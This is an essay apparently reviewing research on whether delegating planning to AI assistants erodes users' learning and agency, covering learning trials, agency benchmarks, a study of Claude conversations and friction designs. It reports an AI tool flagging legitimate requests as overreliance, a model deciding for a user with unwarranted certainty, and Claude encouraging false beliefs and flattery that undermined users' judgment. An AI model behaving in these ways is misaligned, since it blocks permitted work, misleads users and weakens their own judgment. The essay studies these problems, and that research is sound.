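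The gain may be narrower than it sounds, because GPT-4o graded the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied, so people could score well by imitating its format. When other people chose between pairs of letters in the first experiment, they preferred those from the AI group 54% of the time, a real but small improvement over the 50% for letters by people who had practiced alone. The experiments also didn't test persistence, because everyone spent only a few minutes on one letter.

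In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that the benefits of using AI lasted a week. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Half could use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI and returned a week later for another test and essay, also without AI.

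Students who had been free to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test and 5.1 points higher on the second. Their later essays were also clearer and more relevant to the question. In the first session, they had spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. This is direct evidence that people can move effort from one part of a task to another and benefit from it.

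They had good reason to, because they knew that tests would follow and that their pay depended on how they did. They also had little else to do in the lab. Contractor and Reyes point out that students elsewhere often use AI to finish early, and that doing so might erase the gains.

The researchers also compared students who had used AI mainly for explanations with those who had it do the writing. Students who delegated the writing produced much better essays while they had AI, but a week later their essays were not clearly better than the control group's. Their advantage on the later test was 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 for students who had asked for explanations. Neither figure is statistically reliable, and the difference between them is small, so these results support asking questions less strongly than the programmers' scores seem to.

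### What larger bodies of evidence show

Results are mixed, but two meta-analyses estimate positive average effects. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics, estimates a moderate benefit of 0.50 standard deviations, with a plausible range from zero to 0.72, and reports weak evidence against publication bias. For programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found a small average effect on learning, between 0.06 and 0.21 depending on which study it left out, and no sign of publication bias.

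Publication bias arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published, which makes the average result misleading. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, by František Bartoš and colleagues, examines 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses of AI and learning. It reports extreme differences between studies and strong evidence of severe publication bias. An earlier reanalysis, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, found no evidence of an effect after adjusting for the bias. These findings undermine claims that AI generally improves learning, but they don't show that AI generally does harm.

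An average would be hard to interpret even without this bias. *ChatGPT in Education* (2025) reports that studies often define ChatGPT use loosely, compare it with unsuitable alternatives and measure outcomes with no clear link to lasting learning. GPT Base and GPT Tutor ran on the same model but had different effects on the same exam, so an average of their effects would describe neither.

Grades from ordinary courses are also inconclusive. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams. But exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and pressure, so AI may not have caused the gap. The pilot had too few students to detect any plausible difference between those who used AI in different ways. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Strömberg and colleagues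 in which AI raised homework scores and lowered exam results, mostly for students who finished their homework suspiciously fast.

The calculator research cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives some reason for optimism. But the paper's summary of it doesn't separate tests taken with calculators from tests taken without them, and only tests without them measure unaided performance. GPT Base also differs from a calculator in that it would do a whole problem, not just the arithmetic.

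There is hardly any evidence on skilled people who have used AI for months. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes one contested example, a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, they found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterward. The doctors may have lost some skill, but the patients before and after also differed in ways that affect how often doctors find growths.

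### From fractions to planning

None of these experiments tested how people plan alone after planning with an assistant. The closest is Wong and Qiu's, in which students later invented a product without AI. But inventing a product in one sitting doesn't involve choosing a personal goal or working out how to reach it over two years.

Nearly all the tasks had answers that other people could mark, and researchers or teachers had set the goals. This matters most for persistence. Someone who skips a fraction problem has failed at it, but the nurse might drop a career plan because she has realized she wouldn't enjoy the job. Liu's participants also had nothing at stake in the last three problems. The nurse might work much harder at a question about her own life, or avoid it because so much depends on it.

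She also has little skill to lose in planning career changes. But she may lose more if she has the assistant plan her week, her savings and her children's summer holidays as well, because planning these gives people regular practice at noticing what depends on what.

Writing a well-formed goal or an if-then plan is like writing the cover letters, because the format is visible in the finished text. The nurse could probably learn to write one by reading a few good examples. Working out why a plan might fail is more like finding errors in code, because a finished schedule doesn't show the arrangements someone had to rule out.

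## Whether delegating planning reduces agency

Agency is a person's capacity to set, understand, revise and pursue goals they endorse. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it more loosely, as people's capacity to "willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment", which doesn't require them to understand their goals.

People who argue about AI and agency often mean different things by "agency." Some mean feeling in control, while others mean actually having control, so that a person's choices affect what happens. Some mean endorsing a goal on reflection, as when the nurse still wants to be a data analyst after thinking about why she wants it and what she would give up. Others mean being able to revise a goal, which requires her to notice reasons for changing course and know how to do it.

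A person can have some of these without the others. The knowledge workers who had to fill in Kewenig's planning panels felt slightly less in control, although they were making more of the decisions themselves. Someone can have complete control over whether she spends the evening on her phone and still wish every night that she hadn't. A soldier who has signed on for six years may fully endorse the goal but be unable to change it.

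### From less thought to less agency

The worry that delegating planning reduces agency can be put as an argument:

1. People who delegate planning think less about the goal.
2. People who think less about a goal understand it less well, including why they want it and what it depends on.
3. People who understand a goal less well are less able to endorse it on reflection or to revise it.
4. Endorsing and revising goals are part of agency.
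5. So people who delegate planning have less agency over their goals.

Hardly any study has measured how much people think about their goals, so the first premise has little direct evidence. Whether the second holds depends on which thoughts people skip. The nurse learns little about her goal by working out which evening the course meets, but she might learn a lot by asking herself whether she would miss her patients. She may also have spent years thinking about leaving the wards before she opened a chatbot.

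The third premise is doubtful when applied to endorsement. The nurse never reasoned her way into wanting her children to be well, yet she would endorse that goal more firmly than any career plan. The premise is more plausible when applied to revision. The project is in her plan because employers ask for examples of past work, and if she doesn't know that, she may drop it when she gets busy.

Someone could reject the fourth premise by saying that agency just means getting what you want. On that view, an assistant that gets the nurse a better job has increased her agency, no matter how little she thought about it. The conclusion also applies only to a single goal. If she hands the holiday rota to an assistant and uses the time to decide what to do about her marriage, she may have more agency over her life even if she has less over the rota.

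### A week that someone else planned

Suppose an assistant plans the nurse's week, putting every shift, school run and study session where she would have put it if she had spent Sunday evening planning. She can change anything, and if asked, she would say this was the week she wanted.

If she had planned the week herself on Sunday, she might have noticed that it was the third in a row without time for her sister, and wondered whether the course was worth it. A plan that fits her current priorities perfectly gives her no reason to question them. The loss from one such week is hard to see and hardly matters, since people seldom reconsider their priorities while scheduling routine appointments, but a year of them might matter more.

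Suppose the nurse's secretary of many years makes the same plan. The nurse skips the same thinking, yet most people would say that an executive with a good secretary has more control over her life than one without. Anyone who is comfortable with the secretary but uneasy about the AI assistant must therefore be worried about something other than the thinking she skipped.

The secretary works for the nurse, while the assistant belongs to a company with its own interests. The nurse also knows from experience where the secretary's judgment is poor. These are reasons to think she has less control with the assistant, even in a week when nothing goes wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about doctors, who control both a patient's access to medicine and much of what she understands about her own health. This control creates a potential for disempowerment,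 which becomes actual only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers her interests. Doctors have ethical training and professional rules to prevent this.

The example of the secretary also suggests a more general objection, which is that delegating is a way of exercising agency. Nobody can think carefully about everything, so what to leave to others is one of the more important choices a person makes. Sharma and colleagues accept part of this, noting that adults sometimes give up authority voluntarily and that deferring to someone isn't a problem in itself.

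This seems right when a person has decided to delegate something, knows roughly what she is handing over, and can take it back. People who use assistants may not meet these conditions. The nurse who asks for monthly steps may also, without deciding to, let the assistant assume that she can study in the evenings.

People may also delegate out of habit. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 students 16 small jobs on a website, such as creating a post or deleting a user. Fifty of the students had an AI assistant. Use of the assistant depended far more on the student than on the job, and the researchers found no sign that students avoided delegating riskier jobs, such as deletions. But nothing on the website mattered to the students, so they had little reason to decide case by case.

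### When planning is the obstacle

Delegating planning can increase agency for people who know what they want but struggle to plan for it. Someone with attention difficulties might have good reasons for wanting to finish her degree, yet miss each deadline because she can't hold the steps in mind long enough to put them in order. If an assistant ordered them for her, she would lose very little thought about the goal itself. She may even think about it more, since she would no longer spend her evenings trying and failing to make a timetable. Her agency would increase because she could better pursue a goal she already endorsed.

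Some Claude users whom Sharma's group classed as severely dependent said things like "my brain cannot hold structure alone" and asked whether to shower or eat first. Many also dismissed other kinds of support and were distressed at the thought of reaching a message limit, so the concern about them is reasonable. But the remark about structure could just as well come from someone who is coping for the first time in years, and researchers could easily mistake that person for someone in trouble.

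Sharma and colleagues treat dependence and the loss of skills as risk factors for disempowerment, not as disempowerment in themselves. Someone who has satellite navigation but can no longer navigate by the stars isn't disempowered in their sense, because the lost skill wasn't essential to seeing the world accurately, judging it by her own values or acting on those values. Planning, however, is often essential to acting on one's values. The student can't lose a planning skill she never had, but she could lose the assistant if the company raises the price or withdraws the model.

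The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers would say that the student's assistant could be part of her mind. In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, they imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, which someone with an ordinary memory would recall. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. Applied to planning, this argument challenges the first premise. If the assistant is part of the student's mind, some of her thinking takes place outside her head, so she hasn't thought less about her plan.

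Clark and Chalmers counted a useful object as part of someone's mind only under certain conditions. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily, and automatically trusts its contents. He also consciously endorsed each entry at some point, which is why it is there, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this last condition was necessary. An assistant on a phone meets the first two conditions fairly well, but its plan may contain a great deal that the user has never considered, let alone endorsed.

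Clark's own advice suggests that assistants shouldn't meet the condition about trust either. He told Miriam Frankel, a science journalist, to treat AI like a colleague who "sometimes has great ideas, but sometimes is entirely off the rails", which is less trust than people need to have in their own memory. Frankel (2025) also reports in *AI may blunt our thinking skills* that Clark considers extending the mind neither good nor bad in itself, and that he worries about what happens when online services fail.

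The idea of the extended mind may even make the worry about agency more serious. Frankel describes an experiment in which people typed a list of words to help them remember it, and researchers secretly added another word. People were highly confident that the extra word had been on their original list. If the student's assistant is part of her mind, a company that changes how the assistant ranks her priorities is altering part of her mind, and she may not notice.

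### Coming to value a suggested goal

Suppose the nurse had never thought of data analysis until an assistant suggested it. She took the suggestion because she was tired and it sounded sensible. Two years later, she loves the work and would defend the choice.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in the 1970s that people act freely when they are moved by desires they want to have. On this influential view, the nurse acts freely if she now identifies with her wish to be an analyst, however she came to have it. The view is plausible because almost everyone gets their goals from parents, friends, teachers or books, and it would be odd to say that a doctor whose mother suggested medicine has never been the author of her own career.

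However, whatever caused a person to adopt a goal might also have caused her to endorse it. People tend to grow fond of what they have put two years into, so the nurse might have come to love midwifery just as much. Sturgeon and colleagues cite some philosophers who hold that agency requires "sourcehood", meaning that a person is the ultimate source of her actions. The doctor might also fail this very demanding standard.

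John Christman, another philosopher, proposed a more useful test. Roughly, a person passes if she would not have resisted acquiring the desire had she paid attention to how she was acquiring it. The nurse would probably pass if the assistant had suggested data analysis because it fitted what she had said about herself, but she might fail if a training company had paid for the suggestion. She can apply this test only if she remembers that the idea came from an assistant, and people in Zindulka's experiment often forgot.

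People also won't necessarily come to endorse a suggested goal. In Chi's experiment, people felt no more ownership of AI-written goals after two weeks than at the start. Two weeks is too short to rule out a later change, but the nurse who comes to love her work may be lucky. While she was only going along with the suggestion, she controlled her career but hadn't endorsed its direction.

### Testing how models treat a user's agency

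Researchers have begun to test whether assistants behave in ways that should support users' agency. HumanAgencyBench tests 25 models on six such behaviors, using 500 requests from imaginary users for each. Sturgeon and colleagues had one language model write the requests and another grade the answers.

| Behavior | Average score |
|---|---|
| Not steering users away from their own values | 42.1% |
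| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% |

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest of them were already much better at asking questions, scoring 62% to 81%.

The third behavior is closest to planning. An imaginary user asks the model to make an important decision, such as whether to quit a job, explains why the model should be the one to decide (stress, for example), and says they will act on the answer. Models typically expressed hesitation and then made a recommendation. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% and xAI's 17.8%.

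But if delegation can be an exercise of agency, a model that refuses to decide may be overriding the user's choice. In the test of values, by contrast, a model scores well by going along with the user, even one who cares more about palindromes than about money. To score well on both tests, a model should respect a person's wish to live by palindromes but resist her wish for someone else to decide about her job. Sturgeon and colleagues defend the difference on the grounds that nobody should rely on a chatbot for a major decision after a single message. That precaution is sensible, but the case for it rests on the quality of the advice as well as on agency. They also warn against treating the scores as an objective measure.

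People also disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people graded some of the answers, each person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The grading model's agreement with the human average was higher, at 0.58, but that average combines conflicting opinions and may not be right.

In October 2026, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues published a larger project, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They tested ten models in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns, with another model playing a user who kept pushing for a bad response. A third model judged whether the assistant had shown helpful behaviors and avoided harmful ones.

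| Part of ImpactBench | Showed helpful behavior | Avoided harmful behavior |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 criteria | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Adapted version of HumanAgencyBench | 72.7% | 45.8% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Cognitive offloading | 51.9% | 22.9% |
| Giving information without taking over the decision | 47.1% | 25.6% |
| Planning-related cognitive intrusion | 34.4% | 0.0% |

The adapted HumanAgencyBench criteria use different scoring, so the higher figures don't show that models have improved since 2025.

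"Planning-related cognitive intrusion" means that a model imposes its own judgment on a user's planning. The score of exactly zero is suspicious, though it would be alarming if every model did this every time. The results table lists a benchmark with the same two scores under another name, "Spillunder Effect", with seven harmful behaviors. If it is the same benchmark, all 420 relevant conversations failed, across ten models that otherwise differed widely in how well they avoided harm. More likely, the criteria are so broad that almost any help with a plan counts as intrusion, or the judging model applied them that broadly. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that the criteria and judgments need an audit before anyone attributes the zero entirely to the models.

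They also report that the judging model agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of cases. But that comparison used four criteria from a different benchmark, so it is weak evidence that the model judges planning reliably.

One of their examples shows how hard these conversations are to judge. An imaginary user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a stable, stagnant job against one in another city. The model offered a way to compare them and asked about money and career growth. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count this as the model substituting its decision for the user's, but the user had asked it to decide. The clearer fault is that the model sounded much more certain than it had reason to be, as it admitted when challenged. This misleads people whether or not they are entitled to delegate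 the choice.

Both projects measure what models do, so neither can show whether anyone ends up with less agency. ImpactBench's failure rates don't show how often the same failures happen in ordinary use, because its users were designed to apply pressure.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and three colleagues studied ordinary use by analyzing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four are affiliated with Anthropic. They used models to classify the conversations so that researchers didn't read private messages. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. This differs from agency in the everyday sense, because someone can be very effective at pursuing a goal that another person has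 manipulated her into and still be disempowered by this definition.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For actions, they measured how much a user delegates decisions that involve her values. Severe potential of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%). Claude most often took over someone's actions by writing a complete script, such as a breakup message, that the user seemed ready to send unchanged. Career decisions were also a frequent subject.

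This measure can't show whether delegation reduces agency, because it is partly based on the assumption that delegation might. The nurse who asks for a complete career plan would probably be rated as having some potential for disempowerment before anyone knew whether the plan suited her. The student with attention difficulties might be rated severe, since the severe category includes people who hand over many decisions in different parts of life.

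Regret is better evidence. Sharma and colleagues looked for users who acted on Claude's words and later said the action hadn't been true to them. They found signs of this in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. These users had control because they pressed send, but they didn't endorse what they had done.

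The true number must be higher, because this method misses everyone who regretted something later or never told Claude. Regret over a career plan might take years to appear. The method also misses people who never realize that anything is wrong, and most of the users who acted on false beliefs that Claude had encouraged went on believing them.

Users' satisfaction doesn't show that they have kept their agency either. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Users may have enjoyed flattery that undermined their judgment, or they may have wanted someone else to decide and been glad when Claude did. The ratings don't show which, and a feeling of control would be just as ambiguous.

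### What people want to keep

In Wheeler's survey, which ran from April to July 2026, participants rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task). Average ratings were highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), lower for work (1.96) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). Participants wanted to hand over the entire task in only 15% of cases, and none of it in 16%.

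Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of automation. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.47 points more automation, while each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with only 0.08 points less. People apparently think more about whether the AI would do a good job than about what they would miss by not doing the task themselves.

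After the researchers adjusted for trust, worry about fulfillment and the area of life, participants were also no less willing to delegate tasks they thought affected their long-term well-being or identity. This gives some reason to doubt that people will naturally keep for themselves the decisions that make them who they are. However, adjusting for trust could hide some caution, because people may trust an AI less when a task is personal. The participants were also unusually familiar with AI and were judging imaginary agents.

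Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favor "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps authority over the important decisions. One participant wanted an AI to work "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". The researchers recommend asking separately how much of a task the AI carries out, how involved the person stays, who leads, and who has the final say. This is better than asking only how much people want to automate, because the nurse could let an assistant draft her whole plan and still insist on choosing the career herself.

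Only 8.8% of the usable written answers explicitly mentioned keeping the right to review, approve or make the final decision. Other respondents may have taken this for granted, so the low figure doesn't show that they don't care about it. Keeping the final say may also protect people less than they expect. Someone approving a Thursday appointment knows what she is agreeing to, but she could have complete authority over a two-year career plan and still not understand it well enough to know when to reject it.

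## Design choices that keep users thinking

Having the final say over a plan does little for users who approve it without thinking. Designers can encourage them to think in four ways. The assistant can give a hint instead of a full plan, which leaves users the rest of the work. It can delay its answer, which gives them time to form their own view and compare it with the assistant's. It can require them to write something first, so they can't simply adopt whatever they read. It can also show them how much they have been delegating to it, so they can decide whether they mind.

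Researchers have tried these designs mostly on schoolwork, fractions and office tasks, so applying them to a career plan involves some guesswork.

### Hints, questions and learning modes

An assistant can leave part of the work to the user by giving a hint, which names the next step, or a partial answer, which completes only one step. In the Turkish math trial, students whose chatbot gave hints avoided the lower exam scores that came with ordinary ChatGPT. *Designing Against Deskilling*, by Maier and colleagues, also cites a note-taking experiment in which people stayed more engaged when the AI gave limited help than when it did the whole job.

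OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now offer this kind of help through ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode, which emphasize guiding questions and support for the student's own reasoning. The Turkish trial is encouraging for such modes, but its chatbot had verified solutions and teachers' instructions, which a student who switches on Study Mode for homework can't count on.

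*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a Google model built for teaching. The trial ran in May and June 2025 on Eedi, a math platform that hundreds of UK secondary schools use. The researchers randomly assigned students to get either ready-written hints or a one-to-one chat with a human tutor or with LearnLM supervised by a tutor. They concluded that AI tutoring can be safe and effective. But a student using a learning mode at home has no tutor to step in when a question confuses her, and she can switch back to ordinary answers at any time.

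Ordinary access to a chatbot, without a special mode to hold back the answers, doesn't always do harm either, and some students evidently learn from it. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial in which 125 medical students spent a week reviewing orthopedics with ChatGPT or with conventional internet resources. Those with ChatGPT scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an exam they took without it, although 15 students had dropped out before the exam. In another trial, 187 dental students spent a week learning practical skills from videos, and those who also had ChatGPT scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on an unaided test. Having an extra resource may explain much of that second gain.

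### Deciding first, or waiting

Cognitive forcing functions come from fields such as medicine, where they include checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied them to AI advice. The researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavor. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

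Some people saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- They had to click a button to see the suggestion. People may resist advice they didn't ask for, and be more inclined to read an explanation they requested.
- They had to answer first and could then change their answer. This stops the AI's suggestion from becoming their starting point, and a disagreement may make them curious.
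- They had to wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the picture. They could use the time to make their own guess.

| Finding the ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs made people much better at catching the AI's mistakes, and all worked about equally well. But people with no AI got 49% of the questions the AI got wrong right, so its mistakes still misled many people who used the forcing designs. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, people with forcing designs were slightly less accurate when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%.

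A current assistant would make far fewer mistakes about carbohydrates, so forcing would prevent fewer errors, and the small loss on correct suggestions would matter more. If the aim is to get the right answer, the case for forcing weakens as assistants improve. But the case for having the nurse think about what she wants doesn't depend on how often the assistant is wrong.

Later results are mixed. Students who came up with their own ideas before using ChatGPT did better when they worked alone afterward. But the prompts that Ghosh and colleagues attached to AI-written plans had no clear advantage over no prompt. Participants considered the what-if prompt more helpful than the one about assumptions, although those who got the what-if prompt accepted the most faulty work. Neither prompt made the tasks detectably more demanding, so they may not have made people think much harder.

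### An assistant that criticizes

*AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) proposes that AI should be a "provocateur" that critiques the user's work. People can answer a specific objection more easily than they can follow a general instruction to think critically. This approach also requires the user to have produced something to critique. The paper mentions research on design thinking in which chatbots that played a cautious, fault-finding role led to better ideas.

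The version researchers have built mostly criticizes the AI's suggestions instead. In *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024), an AI suggests criteria for shortlisting rows of data, such as a list of candidates, and adds short "provocations" about possible biases or oversights in those criteria. The user reads the AI's criteria and provocations but might not write anything herself.

*It makes you think* (2025) tested provocations with 24 people and reported that the provocations prompted critical thinking and reflection. How people experienced them depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much they knew about it, whether they could act on the criticism, and how responsible they felt for the result. The study leaves measuring any effect to future research.

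Sendfull's *Cognitive Offloading to AI* (2026), a design newsletter, describes a larger trial of AI that criticizes people's own drafts. In the trial, 1,625 students gave feedback on each other's work, and an AI flagged weak comments and encouraged the students to revise them. After four weeks, the researchers withdrew the AI from one group, and those students immediately went back to writing shorter, more generic comments. Students who got a checklist in its place did better than students with nothing, but worse than those who kept the AI.

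The AI had improved the students' comments without teaching the students to notice the same faults themselves. That would be a poor result for a school, but it might be good enough for the nurse, who needs one sound plan and can keep using the assistant until she has it.

### Telling people how they use the assistant

Maier and colleagues tested whether people would hand less work to an AI assistant if they saw how much they were handing over. In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practiced ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without help. A control group practiced alone, while the others had an assistant that explained the method by default but gave the full answer on request. The researchers call such a request "answer offloading". To the assistant, they randomly added feedback, a reward, both or neither.

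The feedback was a short note that a language model wrote after each practice problem. Its three parts covered how the person had used the assistant, what that meant for the practice they got, and something to notice about their own understanding. Below the note, a bar placed the work somewhere between "All with you" and "Mostly the assistant". People who read a clear solution often feel that they could have produced it, and the note was meant to correct this impression. The researchers barred the model from praising, blaming or advising anyone, since people might then ask for less help just to please the researchers.

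A correct answer earned a reward of 10 points if the person had asked for nothing or only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for a partial result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. In earlier experiments with reminders, people offloaded less when offloading earned them fewer points. The points in this scheme had no cash value.

| | No AI | Assistant only | With feedback | With reward | With both |
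|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 146 | 137 | 144 | 138 | 139 |
| Used the assistant at least once | – | 69% | 67% | 61% | 53% |
| Asked for at least one full answer | – | 39% | 38% | 41% | 33% |
| Share of problems with a request for the full answer | – | 18% | 13% | 15% | 10% |
| Test score | 65% | 62% | 67% | 58% | 64% |
| Mental effort during practice (1–9) | 7.63 | 7.55 | 7.24 | 7.84 | 7.51 |

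Feedback cut the odds of asking for a full answer by about half (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of answering a test question correctly by about half (odds ratio 1.51, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 2.33).

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, which makes these figures easy to misread. The two groups that had the assistant but no feedback averaged 60% on the test. Applying the odds ratio to that figure gives:

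- Odds without feedback: 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.50
- Odds with feedback: 1.50 × 1.51 = 2.27
- As a percentage: 2.27 / 3.27 = 69%

This suggests a gain of nine percentage points, but the averages differed by only 5.3 points, about a third of a question on a six-question test. The odds ratio describes the change for a person of a given ability. Many participants would have got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong anyway, so the group average moved less. Requests for full answers fell by 5.1 points.

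The evidence for these gains is also fairly weak. Maier and colleagues predicted the direction of each effect in advance and used one-sided tests. With the more usual two-sided tests, both odds ratios would narrowly miss significance, though a simpler comparison of averages shows a clearer drop in requests for answers. Participants took the test right after practice, so nobody knows whether the gain would last a week. People who got feedback did about as well as those who practiced without AI, so the feedback may have prevented a small loss, but it didn't make the assistant a better way to learn fractions than practicing without it.

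It isn't clear why the feedback worked. About as many people asked for at least one full answer with feedback as without it, but those with feedback were less likely to keep asking. After asking for one answer, people asked for the next one too in 56% of cases with feedback and 70% without, which fits the idea that the feedback interrupted a habit. It doesn't seem to have worked by improving people's judgment of their own ability, because those who got it were no better at predicting their test scores or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Some people may also have taken a bar that read "Mostly the assistant" as mild disapproval, despite the neutral text above it.

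The reward had no detectable effect on requests for full answers or on test scores, and its estimated effect on scores was slightly negative. It did make people use the assistant less overall. They may also have asked for less guidance, even though guidance would not have reduced their points and might have taught them something. One participant wanted a push in the right direction "so i easily earn 5 points", although they could still have earned all 10 after a hint.

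The assistant's default of giving answers only on request may have mattered more than either addition. People who had only the assistant scored 2.6 points lower than the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to request an answer explicitly discouraged people from doing so. Fewer than 40% ever did, while in Liu's second fraction experiment, 61% of the people who reported how they had used the assistant said they had used it mainly for answers. The explanation is plausible, but Maier's experiment didn't include an assistant that gave answers by default. It also can't rule out a loss as large as the six points in Liu's experiment, since the plausible range runs from 10.3 points lower to 5.1 points higher.

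### What friction costs

People tend to dislike designs that demand more effort. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants considered the forcing designs more complex, and that participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. The planning panels that Kewenig and colleagues tested led to better briefs but made the AI seem less helpful. A company that chose designs by user ratings could easily drop the effective ones. Feedback may be an exception, since people who got it reported no more effort than people with the plain assistant, but the researchers didn't ask participants whether they liked it.

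People also get around restrictions. Maier and colleagues cite research in which students bypassed a teaching assistant's guardrails to get complete answers. The nurse could do this in seconds by opening another chatbot, or by typing "not sure" into every box until the plan appeared.

Withholding answers may be hardest on the people who most need help. It can demotivate weaker students and make them more dependent on the system, according to another study that Maier and colleagues cite. In Maier and colleagues' own transcripts, one participant asked how to work out a problem and then offered two wrong values. After the assistant had twice replied that the value was wrong and the subtraction needed redoing, the participant asked for the answer. A hint does little for someone who can't carry out the step it names, though in this experiment the full answer was at least available.

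There is less evidence that forcing widens the gap between people who enjoy hard thinking and people who don't. Buçinca and colleagues report that people who enjoy it more, which psychologists call having a high "need for cognition", benefited more. This was true for choosing the best replacement when the AI was wrong, but the gains in finding the right ingredient were nearly equal, at 21 points for people high in need for cognition and 17 for people low in it. In the fraction experiment, people who were less confident or less fond of hard thinking asked for more answers, but the feedback wasn't detectably less effective for them.

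In career planning, the biggest risk may be that people give up. Many participants in Schimpf's trial quit during the long written questionnaire, even though they were being paid.

### Who decides when the user should think

In *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI*, Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI meant to protect people's agency can reduce it by deciding when and how they should reflect. In their workshop, 18 graduate students did programming or writing tasks with ChatGPT while ChatWise, a browser extension, commented on their prompts.

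One student said ChatWise helped them "snap out of autopilot mode". Others thought it misjudged them. A student who had finished a program and only wanted ChatGPT to fix a small formatting error got a red warning about direct assistance. Another followed ChatWise's advice to break a problem into smaller steps, but it then flagged the smaller requests too.

Fan and colleagues distinguish task agency (authority over the direction and order of the work), cognitive agency (authority over which thinking to do oneself), and interaction agency (authority over how and when the AI takes part). A compulsory question might protect the nurse's cognitive agency while reducing the other two, or it might not protect even her cognitive agency. The student with the formatting error, for example, had already done the hard thinking and sensibly chosen what to delegate, but got a warning as if that choice were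 a lapse.

They also describe four tensions. Users want help but also reflection, prompts early enough to matter but also room to work things out, feedback that is visible but not distracting, and a system that adapts to them but remains under their control. Timing was a particular problem. One student said ChatGPT "already gave me the answer so I could easily ignore" ChatWise, and 10 of the students' 17 storyboards for a better version placed its comments before the user's prompt went to ChatGPT.

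Fan and colleagues recommend that such a system take account of what the user has already done and let her dispute its judgment. She should be able to choose when to reflect, return to earlier feedback, keep feedback small until she wants the details, and adjust how the system adapts to her. They haven't tested whether these features help. The students also had backgrounds related to AI and interface design, so they may have wanted more settings than most people would.

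These recommendations conflict with Sendfull's advice that moments of reflection should be "non-optional". The newsletter describes a study in which self-reflection prompts alongside AI help made no difference, because the convenience of the AI overshadowed them. If the nurse can dismiss every question, she will probably do so when she is tired, which may be when she most needs them, but requiring her to answer overrides her choice about how to spend her own evening.

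The conflict is much smaller when people choose the friction in advance. A student who enrolls in a math course has more or less agreed to do exercises. The nurse has made no such agreement, but on Sunday she could tell the assistant to ask for her ideas before offering its own, and to hold her to this on Wednesday night. The assistant would then be carrying out her own decision, provided she could cancel the arrangement. None of these studies tested an arrangement like this.

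Removing all friction would also take some of the choice away from the user. If an assistant immediately produces a complete plan, its designers have decided that she will see a finished goal before she has thought of one. Maier's default seems a reasonable compromise, since people got guidance first but could get the answer by asking once.

### Which design suits the nurse's request

The designs would leave the nurse with different parts of the planning.

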